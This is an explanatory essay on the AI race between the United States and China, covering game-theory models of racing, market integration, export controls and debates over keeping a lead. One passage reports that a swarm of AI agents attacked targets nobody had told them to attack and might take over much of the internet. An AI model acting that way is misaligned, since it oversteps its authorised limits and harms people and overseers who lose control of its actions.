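# The AI race between nations and whether market integration can make it less dangerous

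## What an AI race between states is, and what market integration means

An AI race between states is a competition in which governments speed up the development of artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will reach the finishing line first. Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China. Writers disagree about where the finishing line is. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) place it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Others place it further off, at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.

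States race for the first-mover advantage, which is how much better off a state is if it reaches advanced AI first than if its rival does. Nobody can measure this advantage yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers think it could amount to control of the world. Talk of a race has become common in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

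Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Even if they are right, there could still be a race, because the definition depends on fear, and a government can fear a rival that isn't racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) expresses some suspicion of that fear. It says that politicians and business leaders in the United States, and to some degree in China, describe AI as a contest in which one nation's gain is another's loss, then use that description to argue against regulating AI at home.

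### Companies, weapons and states

AI companies also race each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on simulation games to distinguish three kinds of race: between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. These are hard to separate because governments own so little of what they would race with. Companies hold practically all the leading AI models. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, puts the private share of the world's AI computing capacity at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Governments therefore race mostly by subsidising companies, freeing them from rules, or keeping their best products from foreign buyers.

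A government can slow all the companies under its laws at once, but no higher authority can stop a race between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states therefore rely on their own strength for security, even when they have no wish to dominate anyone. Not every state is racing. Späth thinks that the United States and China are in a winner-takes-all race, while other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes by adapting open-source models, which anyone may download.

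An arms race is a contest for superior armed forces, and AI is already part of one. According to Späth, the Pentagon's Maven system helped US planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. The race for AGI or superintelligence overlaps with this contest but differs in that its object is a general-purpose technology, so the same system may serve a hospital, a bank and an air force. Rivals cannot count it as they count planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so they may disagree badly about who is ahead. The race also carries a danger that warships never posed, which is an uncontrolled superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a public cost because it would harm both the country that built it and its rival.

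*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes the race to superintelligence from the broader goal of keeping a technological lead over China, which a state can pursue without racing to build superintelligence. They believed the broader goal was the dominant view in US politics at the time.

### Why states may race when they would rather not

States can end up in a race even if none of them plans to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as a situation in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Suppose a country builds a huge data centre to protect its networks from hackers. Its neighbour cannot see what runs inside, so it has to allow for an attack and builds a bigger one. The dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations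 from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because a model that finds security holes can help to patch or exploit them.

The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment from the 1950s, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells. The police hold two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and both fare worse than if they had stayed silent. In the AI version, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing lets a state win if its rival pauses and avoid defeat if its rival races, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

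In a trust game, which many writers call a stag hunt, restraint is the best choice if the other side also holds back. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* uses the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, to show how states can fail to reach a bargain they all want. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, so a hunter who suspects that his partner will run off after a hare does better to catch a hare himself. Two states in this position would each gladly pause if the other did, but they race because neither is sure that the other will.

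The table below shows how the trust game differs from the prisoner's dilemma. The trust-game column uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, in the order that fits their verbal account of the game. The prisoner's dilemma column differs in only one entry.

| What happens | What the state gets in a trust game | What it gets in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
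| It races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the trust game, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a state does better to hold back if it thinks *p* is above one in nine. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in giving a larger payoff to a state that races while its rival holds back, which makes racing the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back.

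Writers on the AI race disagree about which game describes it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon put "a prisoner's dilemma" on their cover, while a post on the online forum LessWrong is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust game. The results of the models are more qualified than the titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater, although countries may still race. Roussel and colleagues get both games from one model by varying, among other things, the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control. If the game depends on quantities like these, then anything that changes what a state loses by coming second, as trade might, could change the game.

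### Market integration and its two forms

Market integration is how much countries trade, invest and share knowledge across borders. For AI, it helps to distinguish between two kinds of exchange.

Input integration is cross-border trade in the chips, chipmaking tools, minerals, computing services, talent and know-how used to make AI. For example, a Chinese laboratory might buy American chips. Much of this trade concerns compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. Gain-sharing integration is cross-border access to the gains from AI, meaning products, services, profits and ownership. For example, a Chinese fund could own shares in an American AI company, if both governments allowed it.

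Access to chips and access to the gains from AI may have opposite effects on a race. Chips that go to a rival help it catch up, which may make the race more dangerous. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states are most tempted to cut corners when neither is ahead. Access to the gains affects a state's motive for racing but not its ability to race. Abraham and colleagues assign a payoff to the country that comes second, since it can still adopt the AGI that the other has built. The larger this payoff is, the less a government has to fear from losing.

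However, trade in inputs can also stabilize a rivalry, and sharing gains can turn into supplying inputs. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and according to the "silicon shield" argument, a Chinese military takeover would be extremely damaging as long as nobody can replace its factories. A subscription to an AI service gives customers a share in the gains, but they can also use a strong model's output to train a cheaper one and come close to copying it, which is called distillation. Späth reports that US companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this.

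Governments that want less input integration usually use export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods or services abroad or require a license for it. Abraham and colleagues note that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to promote innovation at home and to keep critical technology from competitors. China and the European Union have taken similar initiatives.

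### Who depends on whom

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, but other companies make them. According to Späth, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the most advanced chips, though this estimate relies on sources from 2021 to 2024 and the share may have changed since. Most of the rest come from South Korea, mainly from Samsung. Chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and almost all of these come from the Dutch company ASML. Its machines contain critical American components, which has allowed Washington to press the Netherlands to refuse export licences for China, even though China was ASML's biggest market in 2025. The supply chain also depends on rare earths, a group of metals used in semiconductors and other electronics. China has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine them, so even ore mined elsewhere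 is mostly refined in China.

The other end is a worldwide market for AI services. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The suppliers are far more concentrated than the users. Nearly every leading model comes from an American or Chinese company (Späth names France's Mistral as the one exception), and the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Späth describes the physical part of this chain as a web of mutual but asymmetric dependency. The United States can influence ASML's exports because the Netherlands relies on it for components and security,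 whereas China's control over rare earths does not depend on a third country in this way.

### Four views of what to do

Some want democracies to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. On this view, democracies have to get it first and deny their rivals the means to build it. Advocates of agreed restraint, including Katzke and Futerman, share this premise but argue that a technology able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it, and might provoke a war before it was finished. Supporters of market integration would bind the rivals together through trade, so that the country that comes second still shares in the gains and has less reason to gamble on coming first. Sceptics point out that every advanced chip a rival buys may speed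 its progress, and that a supplier can cut off its customers. Scholars speak of "weaponised interdependence" when a state uses a chokepoint in a shared economic network to coerce or monitor others.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. All four views depend on how decisive an advantage the first country would gain, because a small advantage leaves little to win, give up or share. The case for restraint also depends on competition lowering safety in practice, not only in theoretical models. Supporters and sceptics of market integration disagree about whether trade has ever restrained rivals or has only flourished while they were at peace. Earlier technology races bear on that question, as does the dispute over whether trade between the United States and China since 2022 has eased or intensified their race.

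## How competition leads rivals to accept more risk

Models of an AI race start from a trade-off between speed and safety. Testing takes time, and researchers working on how to control a system could instead be making it more powerful, so a more careful state is more likely to come second. In these models, how much care rivals give up depends on a few quantities, some of which trade could change.

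### The leader's margin and the loser's fear

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

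A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can accept defeat, which gives it 1 − *e* with probability *s*, or (1 − *e*)*s* on average. It can also overtake, but only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D*. The laggard does better to overtake whenever *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore go no higher than *D*/*e*, so it chooses that level of safety, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

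With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to draw level, which would be worth exactly as much to it as accepting defeat. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety doubles to 0.5. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Safety improves without either side becoming more skilful or virtuous, because a laggard with less to fear from defeat is less of a threat to the leader.

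In the formula, the two forms of market integration may have opposite effects on a race, since sharing the gains lowers enmity (*e*) while trade in inputs lowers the lead (*D*). If a broad trade deal cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 but also cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, safety would still be 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, but they don't discuss how it would affect the lead.

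Safety also depends on how much a team can gain by skimping on it. Cutting corners seldom changes who wins if teams differ greatly in capability. But if they hardly differ, the only equilibrium (a situation in which no team gains by changing its strategy alone) is for no team to take any precautions. Governments can do little about this, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where skimping on safety gains a team little.

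In their model the closest races are the most dangerous, because the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none once the lead is gone. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that may deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks, and its results are more complicated. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard will gamble. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it has a fair chance of winning without the gamble.

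Holding a rival back may not make a race safer. A hostile rival that is slightly behind may be more dangerous than one that is level or one that has no hope of winning. The model can't settle which of these describes China, because that is a question of fact.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

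| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close has only an average chance of gaining anything by cutting corners, while the extra danger is certain. If all teams' positions are known, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak.

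In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption of complete ignorance was close to the truth, when developers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard powerful AI would be to build. The assumption is less plausible now that companies publish test scores with each new model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their knowledge to themselves when enmity is high, or when capability matters more than risk-taking in the race, but they also warn that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore any agreement.

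Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are more hopeful about openness. They model states racing to use a dangerous new military technology, and their main addition is decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, but those that learn they are close may cut safety measures to win. On balance, a race is less risky when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

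These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Racing to the Precipice* the race is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, yet public information is still safer than private information in the right-hand column of the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and raises the risk for everyone, so a government that wrongly believes it is losing would be better off knowing the truth.

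Trade makes secrets harder to keep. A rival can subscribe to an AI service and test the model, and a chip exporter knows roughly how many chips its customers have bought. This can ease or intensify a race, depending on what the rivals learn.

### Two countries, one prize and a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues leave out differences in capability and focus on the prize. Two countries each choose, once and simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to managing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting its rival's AGI. If either country accelerates, both lose *C*, which represents the extra danger of misuse, loss of control, or a crisis between great powers.

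Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Racing is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *C*.

The left side is what a country can expect to gain from a head start. If this gain is larger than the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust game in the previous section.

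Abraham and colleagues give no numerical example, so the figures in the next table are only illustrative. The table also sets *x* to 0, which means that a country that accelerates alone always wins, whereas the original model leaves the slower country some chance. The condition for a prisoner's dilemma then becomes (*A* − *B*)/2 > *C*. Each entry is what a country can expect to get, with the shared cost fixed at 25.

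| | *A* = 100, *B* = 20 | *A* = 100, *B* = 60 | *A* = 150, *B* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 80 | 105 |
| It races alone | 75 | 75 | 125 |
| Both race | 35 | 55 | 80 |
| It holds back alone | −5 | 35 | 35 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma |

When coming second is worth only 20, racing gives a better payoff than holding back whatever the rival does (75 against 60 if the rival holds back, and 35 against −5 if it races). If coming second is worth 60 instead, racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that holds back, because mutual restraint gives 80 and racing alone gives 75. If the prize for winning then grows to 150, racing against that rival becomes the better choice again.

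The second-mover payoff, *B*, also affects how much the countries must trust each other within the trust game. A country in that game should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With these payoffs, the confidence it needs is the expected gain from a head start divided by the shared cost. When *B* is 60, that is 20 divided by 25, so each country must be more than 80% sure of the other's restraint, which is a lot to ask of Washington or Beijing. A country that shares more of the gains needs less confidence, and if *B* were 80, the threshold would fall to 40%.

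So trade affects the race in this model by changing the gap between *A* and *B*. A deal that added 20 to both payoffs would make both countries richer but leave the race unchanged. A deal that mostly enriched the winner, for example by giving it the whole world as a market, would make the race more dangerous, as the last column shows. Enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* is the same quantity, because winning there is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*, which leaves a gap of *e*.

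The gap also has to shrink for both sides. Suppose China would get 60 from coming second but the United States would get only 20, perhaps because American firms can sell AI services in China but Chinese firms cannot sell theirs in America. The United States is still better off racing whatever China does, and China, knowing this, races too. The original model gives both countries the same payoffs, though Abraham and colleagues say unequal payoffs could change the result.

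The odds of winning matter as well as the prize. If a country that kept to the baseline still had a one-in-four chance of coming first, *A* = 100 and *B* = 20 would already produce a trust game, which would require the same 80% confidence as before. Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In that version, the returns from ordinary AI along the way also affect whether restraint can last.

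### Why a shared danger is a weak deterrent

In this game, even a large danger doesn't stop the race by itself, because a country whose rival is racing suffers the shared loss whether or not it races too. The loss lowers both of its payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't change which is higher. In the middle column of the table, a country with a racing rival gets 55 if it races too and 35 if it doesn't. If the shared loss were twice as large, it would get 30 and 10, and it would still race.

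*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues centrally that competition leads rivals to accept more risk. Economists usually expect competitors to wait when an investment is costly, irreversible and likely to fail, because waiting is more valuable when a mistake would do more damage. According to the paper, this reasoning fails in a race to AGI because failure would harm every player, so the harm cancels out when each one decides whether to wait. Fear of losing the race then becomes the main influence on that decision.

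In the RAND model, however, the shared danger cancels out of a country's decision only if its rival is already racing. If the rival is holding back, accelerating would create the danger, so the country has good reason to weigh it against the prize. A large shared danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, but it can never rule out a race between countries that expect each other to race.

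Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same trap among companies. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed and safety. Once there are enough firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning could lead a government to take the risk first if it expected its rival to take it.

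Another of their results is that when there are few competitors, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they can then put more into safety as well as speed. This is harder to apply to states, since two governments may not behave like two firms. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rival with fewer chips will be more careful.

### Wanting the prize and ignoring the harm

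A state may race because it wants to win, or because much of the harm it risks would fall on others. These motives call for different remedies, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure them separately. Gan models three AI laboratories rather than states. Each decides how much of its compute to put into making AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

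In the model, a laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. Under a common rule that set the same pace for everyone, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. Racing laboratories require 8.3%, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, another 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 or so from the contest for the prize. Racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

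How much of the risk the contest explains depends on whether one removes it before or after the laboratories' disregard for some of the danger they create. If the prize no longer went to the fastest laboratory, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. If the laboratories first took into account all the danger that their own research adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private advantage of speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

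Gan's result on the size of the prize is the most useful one for a race between states. In the baseline, the winner's prize is half of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and the other half goes to them whoever wins. Cutting the prize to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and raising it to three-quarters increases the chance to 81%. The prize plays the same role as the gap between *A* and *B*, although this model has a different structure. Sharing more of the gains reduces the risk by weakening the wish to win, but a 49% chance of catastrophe is still appalling and far above what the common rule achieves. The risk stays high because each laboratory still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

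Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until the laboratories race at a speed chosen beforehand. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, produces that speed. As Gan acknowledges, the contest accounts for a large share of the 8.3% mostly because of the chosen speed.

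### Safer technology can mean a faster race

Making AI technologies safer can encourage rivals to deploy them, an effect that *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes as risk compensation. When rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, work that makes those technologies safer does less good than it should, and it may even increase the danger. A state that would never have deployed a system with a one-in-three chance of disaster might well deploy it at one in ten.

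Gan's laboratories behave similarly, though in their case safety work still helps on balance. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the laboratories did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they do speed up, it falls only to 66%. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety, five times the baseline, lowers the chance only to 54%, because they again race faster. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%.

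Risk compensation complicates a popular idea for cooperation, that rivals could at least share safety research. In these models, such research is most useful when something also limits the race.

### What the models leave out

The models treat a state as one person with a single set of interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies and can always gain speed by diverting resources from risk management. Real governments answer to voters and companies, which may want different things. If some of them use talk of a race to fend off regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims, the benefits of racing go partly to people who would keep them even if the country came second, and a larger *B* for the nation might not change their minds. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that haste might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows development,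 in which case racing would not bring the head start that their model assumes.

Most of the models of states also have only two players. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own (with enmity at 1 and the same spread of capability as before). But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Two players is a tolerable approximation for now, because nearly every leading AI model comes from an American or Chinese company. It would become a poor one if a restraint agreement between those two countries gave others the chance to catch up.

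The most serious weakness is that nobody knows the values of *A*, *B* and *C*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) advises readers to look only at the order of the numbers in its payoff tables. The order distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a trust game, but it does not show how much trust a country needs, which may decide the outcome of a trust game. The order also depends on the assumption that faster development is more dangerous. That is a claim about how developers behave under pressure, and it needs evidence from outside the models.

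Governments may also disagree about the numbers, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for future work. In the middle column of the table, for example, winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 60. If one government puts the shared cost of acceleration at 25 and the other at 15, the more optimistic government thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The more worried one would hold back if it could rely on its rival to do the same, but it knows it can't, so it races too. Both expect to do worse than if they had held back together.

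## The case for winning: keep the lead and restrict what rivals can buy

People who want democracies to win the race think that coming first is worth a great deal and that coming second to an authoritarian state would be a catastrophe in itself. In the RAND model's terms, they set *A* very high and *B* near zero or negative. A government that accepts those values will hold back only if it is far enough ahead to do so without losing. So advocates of winning want the United States and its allies to build a large lead, partly by refusing to sell China what it needs to catch up.

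### Why second place looks intolerable

*The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is an early statement of this view. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that won the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

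Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what might slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage wouldn't require anything godlike.

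Aschenbrenner also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can rebel. Robots programmed to obey one leader would remove that check. He wants to preserve political systems that can correct their mistakes because, he says, he doesn't know what the right values are. His case therefore doesn't depend on Western values being better. However, he thinks anyone with the power of superintelligence would find it hard not to use it, and he hopes the American constitution would restrain an American government. His argument therefore depends on the constitution surviving a technology that he expects to remove every other check on power.

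In June 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed with Bessent about the danger. He wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

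Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and finds it more asserted than demonstrated. He points out that a better model doesn't build drones, and that a country also needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. Some people who want to win admit that the goal is vague. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said in September 2025 that the United States needs a "metric for winning", according to Axios's *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

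### A lead as a margin for safety

Some advocates of winning also worry about losing control of AI, and they argue that a large lead gives a country time to be careful. Aschenbrenner writes that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead. It might pause for six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or use much of its compute to study how to control AI instead of making it more capable. He thinks a two-year lead would be long enough for this, but that a country only two months ahead would almost certainly rush on for fear of what its rival might do.

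*Racing to the Precipice* supports this argument, since the leader in its model can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. Amodei reasoned similarly in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Asked how he could support export controls after warning about races, he replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

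Aschenbrenner considers an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither would gain much by secretly building more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since a secret crash programme could overturn it. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a treaty that restrains AI has the same weakness.

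Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would stay out of its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. His precedent is the arrangement in which countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. This is a form of gain-sharing integration, but it comes too late to weaken the motive for racing unless China believes the promise in advance. China would have reason to doubt it, because a winner as dominant as he describes could break its word without consequences.

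### Selling to friends, withholding from rivals

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold because they are physical goods that only a few companies can make, all in countries friendly to Washington. Ideas are hard to contain, and Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the essential recipe for a leading model in an hour's phone call. China also has no shortage of electricity, having added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could allow China to catch up.

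Aschenbrenner himself put less weight on chips. In 2024 he praised the export controls but expected China to be able to make adequate chips at perhaps two or three times the cost, and he thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He most urgently demanded better security at American laboratories, because he expected China to steal their algorithms or finished models. Anthropic gives export controls a larger role, and its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits them with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in compute.

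In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap in AI despite the restrictions, although it remains behind in chip production.

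The other half of the strategy is to sell widely to allies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, combined exports of American AI to allies with controls on what rivals could buy. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei similarly called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The commercial reason for selling widely is that a country that doesn't buy American AI may buy Chinese AI instead. When the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, the US government rushed to make a counteroffer.

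Advocates of winning want close market integration within their own camp and very little with the rival camp. This is difficult because goods and services sold to friends can reach rivals. Chinese companies can rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and resellers offer them access to American models through proxies abroad. Each new customer in a friendly country adds another possible route. Anthropic has barred companies controlled by owners based in China, wherever those companies operate. It also hides its models' full reasoning from users, which it says has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around this. Aschenbrenner would limit compute to a smaller group of friendly countries, and he opposes building the largest data centres in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

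### Whether to spend the lead

Advocates of winning the race disagree about whether to slow down. Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI companies must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

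Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws to govern the pace of AI but still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

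*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible if China slows down more. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk, but he also says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about seven months, or nine counting the time American companies keep their best models to themselves. Both figures are less than a year, so gaining even one extra year requires either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down as well.

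ChinaTalk's article suggests how the lead could grow. It draws on an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies make up about half of it by distilling American models. If American companies delayed each release by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

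This is encouraging, but there is little evidence behind the estimate of how much distillation contributes. Delaying releases also wouldn't slow progress inside the laboratories, where Amodei sees much of the danger. Limits on compute or automated research would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects those limits to shrink the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it.

President Trump doesn't want to slow down at all. The day after Amodei's first essay appeared, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted "to keep it that way", as Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, gave the reasoning in a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

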